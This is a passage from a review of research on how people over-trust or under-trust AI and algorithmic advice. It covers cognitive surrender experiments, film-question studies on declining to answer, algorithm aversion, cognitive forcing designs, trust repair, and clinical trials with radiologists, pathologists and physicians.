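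Staff would also underestimate the new version's error rate. They have seen 10 errors in 10,000 judgements, so if they assumed that the unchecked judgements were right, they would estimate an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. Checking less makes the software look more accurate, which makes further checking seem less necessary. Experiments have found that people monitor automation much better when its reliability varies over time than when it stays constant, perhaps because periods of frequent failure remind them that it can fail.

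Some reduction in checking is still sensible, because a check on a better system prevents fewer errors.

### Effort, workload and shared responsibility

Whether a check is worth making depends partly on the true chance of an error, but people have to act on their own estimate of it. They feel the effort of checking immediately but usually see no benefit, because most checks find no error. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when checking became easier or a correct answer earned more, so they seem to weigh effort against benefit.

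Checking advice is harder to justify when people are busy. A dermatologist can easily spend two minutes with a magnifying lens on a quiet afternoon, but when ten patients are waiting, those two minutes delay everyone. People who trust the advice also expect to gain less from checking it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers, who reported on 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those who trusted the AI's abilities more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported evaluating its output more actively. These self-reports don't show whether trust reduced people's effort or whether people who made less effort saw fewer reasons for distrust.

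People also tend to put less effort into a task they share, and they may treat a machine as a partner who is doing part of the checking. Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. In cockpit research, a second crew member did not reduce automation bias. One careful checker might catch 80% of a system's errors. If two people each relax because the other is there, and each independently catches only 50%, together they catch 75%. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people relied less on automation and made fewer commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy.

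### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about the whole, as when they use a calculator.

The researchers ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. In total, 1,372 people solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an answer that comes to mind quickly is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20; the correct answer is 5 cents.

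Participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants answered correctly.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI that was right | With AI that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
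| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

For the second experiment, the last two columns cover only people who opened the chat at least twice, which partly explains why the differences are larger. For the other two experiments, those columns include puzzles for which participants never asked the chatbot.

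In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77.0% compared with 65.3%), although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. The third experiment measured confidence after each puzzle and found it about equally high whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

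People can also be overconfident when AI helps them. Koch describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which access to a language model raised scores on logic problems by about 3 points, while participants overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

Across the three experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer adopted that answer 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all these cases as surrender, but the figure measures only what people answered, not how much they thought about it. Many would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer people tend to reach on their own. In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all puzzles. If it affected only the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, they gave about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations. They followed the wrong advice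 in about 80 of those 100, so in roughly two-thirds of those 80 they would probably have been wrong anyway.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made participants slightly less likely to consult the chatbot, since it left less time to type a question as well as to think. They followed its wrong answers about as often as they did without the limit (72.3% compared with 74.6%), which gives only limited support to the idea that hurried people defer more. The limit more clearly reduced how often people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. This fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2% of the cases in which people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

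In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% among participants without rewards or feedback, and accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. They were also much better at solving puzzles alone, but wrong advice still left them almost 19 points below that level, compared with 12 points for the other group. Rewards and feedback therefore did not clearly reduce the harm done by wrong advice.

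Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. But participants filled out the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so a good experience with the chatbot may have raised some people's trust ratings.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

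Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would decline to answer, which is often the best response to a question they know nothing about. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant saw six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Online text rarely mentions such details, so the language model used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave a wrong answer.

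In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded from it. This time, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people with AI.

The remaining experiments added money for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

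| | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declined to answer** | | | | |
| Experiment 3 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Experiment 4, reminder of the money at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Experiment 5, AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| **Answered correctly** | | | | |
| Experiment 3 | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Experiment 4 | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
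| Experiment 5 | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers for the model's wrong ones. In the fourth experiment, participants with money at stake lost about half a cent per question on average without AI and six cents with it.

In the fourth experiment, the money reduced the number of questions on which people asked for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and it made people more accurate when AI was available. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but money increased that willingness by similar amounts with and without AI. In the third experiment, which mentioned the payments only once at the start, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

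Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation also fits their results: people may have kept the same threshold and believed a wrong answer. Under the payment scheme, answering is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 50% chance of being right. In the third experiment, participants with money at stake had an average confidence of 37.7 out of 100 without AI and 73.5 with it, and someone who is 73.5% confident should answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate trust in the AI from other causes, such as people seeing less downside to answering. If the cause is mistaken confidence, people need better information about the AI, whereas a lower threshold would call for reminders that declining is acceptable.

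### What deliberately wrong advice can show

When advice is usually right, following it is often sensible, and researchers can't easily tell good judgement from blind acceptance. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions the AI got wrong, so deferring to it more could not improve the answers. But participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the questions. They may have trusted the model because chatbots had answered their earlier questions well, which would be a reasonable inference even though it misled them here.

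The experiments therefore show what people do when an AI is wrong, but not how often AI misleads them. Three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on the hardest film question but were often right about the others. With such a model, people who declined to answer less often might get more answers right. Nobody has tested whether people would decline as rarely if the advice were usually correct.

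The results of Shaw and Nave allow a rough estimate of the net effect. In their first experiment, if the chatbot is right on a share *q* of the puzzles, people with access to it answer correctly on

71.0% × *q* + 31.5% × (1 − *q*)

of them. This exceeds the 45.8% that people achieved alone whenever *q* is above about 36%. The chatbot was right about half the time, so people on average did better with it, by about 5 points, despite accepting most of its errors. For people with rewards and feedback, who were better puzzle solvers, the chatbot would have to be right about 53% of the time to be useful. The estimate assumes that people would treat a better or worse chatbot in the same way. It also counts all errors as equal, which would be a poor assumption in medicine.

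In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw calls the experiments a clean demonstration of the phenomenon and not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". Participants used the chatbot for a few minutes, whereas regular users can learn from its mistakes. The conversations that Jones and colleagues studied suggest that users start with high trust. Participants relied heavily on the AI from the beginning, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. In the experiment that compared AI with human advisers, they followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the humans' advice 65% of the time.

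### Scrutiny in real conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined how often people question a chatbot in ordinary use. It analysed 98,007 conversations from two collections, one of publicly shared chats and one of chats whose users had agreed to their use in research. The conversations included 368,644 user replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these replies, and carried on without visibly questioning it in the rest.

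This rate can't be compared directly with the 20% or 42% of wrong answers that participants rejected in the puzzle experiments. Biswas and Lin did not know which of the chatbots' answers were wrong, so a user who never questioned an answer may have been careless or may have received only good answers. A user could also have checked an answer elsewhere without mentioning it, or disbelieved it and closed the chat without replying. A language model classified the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it labelled as questioning the answer, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

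Conversations varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of conversations about technical help, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. One plausible reason is that users who follow wrong technical advice often find out within minutes because the program still doesn't run, while nothing similar alerts them to a weak paragraph.

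Checking an answer often took a lot of work. Nearly a third of the answers invoked research, experts or another authority, although the detection method was imperfect and the true figure may be closer to a fifth. Only 1.33% contained a written web address. Some links may have appeared on users' screens without being saved in the records, but when users saw no link, they had to find the source themselves before they could verify the claim. Asking the chatbot to confirm its answer takes less effort but is a weak check, because the models tested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own.

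When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation, relative to accepting the answer, than when it did not. This is only an association, but it suggests that expressing uncertainty does not often lead people to ask a follow-up question.

### Making people think first

If people accept advice because checking takes effort, designers can make accepting it take effort too. *Cognitive forcing functions* are features that require people to think before they act on advice. A program might hide its recommendation until the user has given an answer, make the user wait briefly, or show advice only when the user asks for it.

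Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested these three designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People using the designs accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's recommendation and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective ones. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, although the puzzle experiments suggest that people who don't enjoy it need more help.

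Requiring people to ask for advice may be too weak a barrier. In the film experiments, people declined only 2% of questions when they had to request the AI's answer and, in a separate experiment, 1% when it appeared automatically, without money at stake.

A design that makes people accept wrong advice less often can also make them reject right advice more often. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities from images, first alone and then with advice from a language model. Some saw the advice with a warning not to rely on it too much, some with the uncertain parts highlighted, and some as reasoning without a stated final answer. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate, because people could also become more likely to reject right advice. In some conditions, people became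 more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

A warning that leads people to reject more wrong advice can also lead them to reject more right advice, so whether it improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a warning reduces people's acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 45%, and of right advice from 85% to 75%. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions where the AI is right 80% of the time, people reject 30 more wrong answers and 80 more right ones, for a net loss of 50 correct answers. At these acceptance rates, the warning raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. It could still be justified for a more accurate system if accepting wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting right advice.

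Researchers are now applying cognitive forcing to longer tasks, in which an AI system shows users a plan before carrying it out. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares prompts about a plan's assumptions with "what if" prompts, and measures how many people then change their rating of whether the plan is ready. A changed rating shows that someone reconsidered the plan, but they may have objected to a sound part, so the study also measures how accurate people's feedback is.

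In the third puzzle experiment, rewards combined with feedback worked better than a general warning because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Shaw and Nave always gave the two together, so their results can't show which was responsible. Money alone had a modest effect in the film experiments. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants learned to tell good advisers from bad ones only when they saw the correct answers. Feedback therefore seems to matter more, but outside a laboratory it often comes late or not at all, as when a dermatologist leaves a melanoma in place.

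## Why people reject advice that is right

A dermatologist can leave a melanoma in place by overruling software that correctly flagged it. If the cancer spreads, the clinic will probably record a doctor's missed diagnosis, and perhaps nobody will ask why the doctor ignored the software. Undertrust is also hard to notice because people who have stopped using a good system no longer see what it gets right, whereas people who accept bad advice may eventually find out that it was bad.

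*Algorithm aversion* is people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when they would accept the same or worse advice from a human. "Algorithm" here includes simple statistical formulas, which most of the early experiments used.

### Seeing the model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and forecast each applicant's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

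Some participants first went through 15 practice cases and saw how the model's forecasts, their own or both compared with the true results, while others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for student success, and 90–97% more for the ranking of US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Of the 741 participants who saw both human and model practice forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. Even these 610 chose it less often than people who hadn't seen its forecasts, though in one experiment this difference could have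 been due to chance. The same thing happened when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

Participants in the first experiment also estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles.

| | No practice | Saw only the model's forecasts | Saw both | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the model | 47% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
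| Estimate for themselves | 37% | 33% | 32% | 14% |

Seeing the model's errors helped people judge it more accurately, but their choices got worse. They had overestimated both the model and themselves, and they corrected their opinion of themselves less. As a result, they relied on the model too little, even though they still overestimated it.

Many people seem to start with impossible expectations of a model. Participants who had seen no airline forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got the equivalent of 6 right. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* explains that people who expect perfection take any error as a sign that the system is fundamentally inadequate, while they more readily blame a human's error on circumstances. Participants also thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes.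 That may be true when the model is a fixed formula, but it was no reason to choose a human here because nobody received feedback during the ten paid forecasts.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They measured how far people moved towards advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

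Weight on advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it fully. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then received the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound too low. The experimenters told some of them that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm when forecasting song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers expected, on average, that participants would give the algorithm less weight than people.

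People can prefer algorithms and still rely on them too little. In one experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt it completely, which would be a weight of 1. They gave it an average weight of 0.34. They should have given advice from one random person a weight of about 0.5, but they gave it 0.24.

Some of what looks like aversion to machines is reluctance to take anyone's advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 people, found that they moved their judgements only 48% of the way towards the advice they received, even when its source seemed high in quality.

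### What reconciles the findings

Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen how well the algorithm performed. Participants in the 2015 experiments who hadn't seen the model's results also preferred it or were indifferent, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Seeing the algorithm make errors probably explains much of the difference, although Logg and colleagues cite older research in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it err.

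Whether people choose an algorithm's estimate also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's past results, and found that 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own.

Expertise can make people more resistant to advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people with 70 professionals who mostly worked in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate than the lay people's when the advice came from an algorithm. This may not be true of all experts, since *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* cites research in which expertise reduced or reversed aversion to algorithms.

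The type of task also matters. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, covering 163 studies. People preferred AI only if they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. They tended to favour it for detecting fraud but not for therapy, job interviews or medical diagnosis. People can also disagree about how personal a task is. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* points out that a recruiter may see sorting CVs as impersonal, while the applicants see it as very personal.

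People's average aversion to AI is now small. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found that responses to AI were 0.21 standard deviations more negative than responses to the human option. At that size, a randomly chosen response to the human option would be more favourable than one to AI about 56% of the time. The difference was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. Robots drew the most negative responses in this meta-analysis, but better responses than intangible algorithms in the other.

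Even if people show almost no aversion to AI advice on average, they can still be averse to it where that does most harm. In another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only evaluated it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *When it really matters* (2026), people were less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was especially important, even though the algorithm was recognisably better than a human expert.

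High stakes can justify extra checks, but not choosing a worse adviser. If the algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, the expert is wrong 20% of the time, and each error causes a loss of *L*, the expected losses are 0.1 × *L* and 0.2 × *L*. The algorithm is the better choice for any *L*, as long as its errors are no more harmful than the expert's.

### Uniqueness, overconfidence and blame

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) argued that patients resist medical AI because they think their own case is unique and expect a machine to overlook what is special about it. But Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the data in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* and found that people preferred the human only when both had equally good records. When people knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred it. In these experiments, good evidence of performance could outweigh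 the worry about uniqueness.

Overconfidence in their own judgement also leads people to reject advice that is right. In the second of the 2015 experiments, some participants were paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5. The easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and fewer of them chose the model, although the target was easier for the model to meet too.

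Professionals may also reject good advice because they fear blame. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred doctors who did not consult an algorithm before making a medical decision. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to ignore software even when it is accurate. The research doesn't show how often doctors act on that fear. Fear of blame can also cause over-reliance, as when hospital rules made it risky for the nurse Melissa Beebe to override a sepsis alert.

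Some of what looks like aversion to AI advice may be caution. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports two experiments in which people took longer to judge advice from AI than from a human. A mathematical model of their decisions suggested that they wanted more evidence before agreeing or disagreeing with the AI's advice.

### The effect of a little control

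People may also reject an algorithm because using it means giving up all control over the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built. In three studies, people were more willing to use the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

People often make a good forecast worse when they change it, but limiting the size of the changes limits the damage. In the first business-school experiment, the model's paid forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average and people's by 27. If people could move each of the model's forecasts by at most 2 percentiles, the average error could not exceed 24, even if every change were in the wrong direction. An organisation whose staff would otherwise ignore the model could therefore gain from allowing small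 changes. The same freedom might make people more willing to use a bad algorithm, so it helps only if the algorithm is worth using.

### When refusal is justified

Rejecting advice is not an error if the person has good reason to think it is wrong in this case. The nurse in Henderson who found a dialysis catheter knew something important that the sepsis protocol did not account for. A patient with dark skin can reasonably refuse to depend on mole software that its makers tested almost entirely on light skin. Like the patients who believe they are unique, this patient thinks the software may not suit their case, but they have specific evidence for it. Starke and Ienca would count this as well-placed distrust if the software is unreliable for such patients. Even if it works well for them, the refusal was reasonable on the evidence available.

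People often fail to distinguish cases where they know more than an algorithm from cases where they don't. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a finding by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong that people with private information weigh algorithmic advice naively, giving it much the same weight whether or not their own information is valuable. Suppose software predicts 40 patients at a clinic tomorrow and the manager expects 60. The manager's forecast may be better if they know about a nearby marathon missing from the software's data, but the software's is probably better if they only have a hunch. A manager who settles on 50 in both cases relies too much on the software in the first and too little in the second.

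People who have a good reason to reject some advice can also use it as an excuse to reject much more. Suppose a doctor has information the software lacks in 10 of 100 cases. The doctor is right in 8 of those cases and the software in 3. In the other 90, the software is right in 81 and the doctor in 63.

| The doctor overrules the software in | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No cases | 3 + 81 = 84 |
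| The 10 cases with extra information | 8 + 81 = 89 |
| Those 10 and 30 others | 8 + 54 + 21 = 83 |

A doctor who overrules the software in 40 cases does slightly worse than one who never overrules it, despite having a good reason in 10 of those cases.

### From overtrust to undertrust, and back

Someone who expects a system to be nearly perfect can come to expect frequent errors after seeing one. Suppose new mole software mislabels 2% of moles, but a dermatologist considers only two possibilities: a 95% chance that it makes one error in 1,000 and a 5% chance that it makes one in five. If the first label is wrong, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, raises the probability of the higher error rate to 91%. The dermatologist's expected error rate jumps from about 1% to 18%, far above the true 2%.

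The same error after 50 correct labels would hardly change the dermatologist's opinion, because software that is wrong one time in five would almost never be right 50 times in a row. An early error can therefore reduce trust far more than a later one. Telling users in advance to expect an error rate of about 2% would make the first error less surprising.

A general warning can also cause undertrust, as it did in experiments by Bo, Wan and Anderson. More specific signals seem to work better. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* also cites work by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues in which warnings and endorsements helped people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases.

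Most research on how trust recovers concerns robots. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 experiments with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall benefit of trying to repair trust over making no attempt was so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful". Trust is even harder to repair after repeated failures. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (World Economic Forum, 2023) describes an earlier study in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three mistakes.

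The cause of a failure also affects how well trust recovers. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining a failure as an error repaired people's view of a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining it as a deliberate choice repaired only their view of the partner's ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners, so people don't always forgive humans more easily.

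Results for AI assistants are somewhat more encouraging. *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant regained more trust by telling users about its mistakes than by staying silent. In an experiment with 261 people at TU Dortmund, human-like responses such as apologies restored the trust people reported about as well as explanations did, but explanations led more people to keep using the system.

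More trust after a failure is an improvement only if the system is accurate enough to justify it. An apology doesn't make software more accurate, so an apology that restores trust may only restore the earlier overtrust. A dermatologist who has stopped relying on mole software could test it by letting it label moles, without using the labels to make decisions, and comparing them with laboratory reports. This would show whether the software's warnings are usually right, but not how many melanomas it misses.

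## Consequences in medical decisions

A biopsy or a later scan often shows whether a diagnosis was right, so researchers can measure how AI advice changes doctors' accuracy. But they can't knowingly give doctors wrong advice about real patients, so most of the evidence on overtrust comes from old images and invented cases.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

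| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. They didn't accept every suggestion. When the suggestion was right, they still gave a wrong rating about one time in five. They may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because no patient depended on their answers.

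A radiologist can't learn much from a single wrong AI suggestion. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians 60 chances to notice the same mistake. The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the drug had the same effect on both groups. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

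| | Experiment 1: useful drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Physicians' rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
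| Physicians' rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average physician gave the useful drug to about 10 fewer of the 30 "less sensitive" patients than of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones, which would mean about five fewer recoveries. These choices also made the false labels look true. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and 14 of the others, because more of the "highly sensitive" patients had received the drug. To notice the mistake, a physician had to compare only the patients who got the drug, 70% of whom recovered in either group.

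In the second experiment, the physicians' average rating of 67.6 was close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. Some physicians may have reported how often treated patients got better without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. They had few untreated patients for comparison, because the average physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been sensible for doctors who knew nothing about the disease and probably assumed that somebody had tested the system. This explains the doctors' early decisions better than their final ratings, given after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments also can't show that attributing the labels to AI made them persuasive, because members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version without that attribution.

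Unlike a label, advice from a language model comes with reasons, and doctors often choose whether to ask for it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, and the group that received the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, so such training doesn't fully protect doctors from AI errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

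*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second trial, tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the group saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light would also be less useful when all the models make the same mistake.

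Doctors may be no more easily misled by AI than by human experts. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Why planted errors exaggerate the harm

Researchers plant many errors in the AI's suggestions so that they have enough to study. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. If 1% had been wrong, the 27 radiologists, who each read 40 mammograms, would have met only about 11 errors between them. The table shows how accurate the radiologists would be if fewer suggestions were wrong, assuming they responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment. At a 5% error rate, for example, inexperienced radiologists would be right in 0.95 × 79.7% + 0.05 × 19.8% = 76.7% of cases.

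| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Inexperienced radiologists | Very experienced radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.7% | 71.3% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| 1% | 79.1% | 81.9% |

Wrong suggestions lowered inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy by 18 percentage points at the experiment's error rate, compared with a system that never errs. The drop would be 3 points at a 5% error rate and 0.6 points at 1%.

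A high rate of planted errors can also make undertrust look like a smaller problem than it would be with a more accurate system. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 68 participants saw 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong, and learned after every case whether the AI had been right. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374) and rejected 16% of the right ones (112). Overtrust was the more common mistake in this study, but if participants behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 5% of the time, they would accept 25 wrong recommendations and reject about 156 right ones out of every 1,000. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

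Both calculations assume that people treat a reliable system the same way they treated an unreliable one. They may well check the reliable system less, and each error would then do more damage than in the experiments.

Some AI systems used in hospitals also make many errors. Sánchez cites an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Hundreds of hospitals had started using it before any independent evaluation. Individual doctors and nurses could hardly have measured these rates, because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

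### Errors that real systems make

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used the real errors of a working AI system instead of planting errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

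The estimate of the share of tumour cells in a sample matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if there are too few, and doctors may then choose the wrong treatment. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25%, the minimum share that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all the aided estimates.

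Yet with the AI's help, the average error in the experts' estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a 10-second limit. Moving an estimate from 80% to 70% when the truth is 65% makes it more accurate but doesn't affect the choice of test, whereas moving one from 24% to 27% does. A system can therefore improve average accuracy and still cause mistakes in the decisions that matter to patients.

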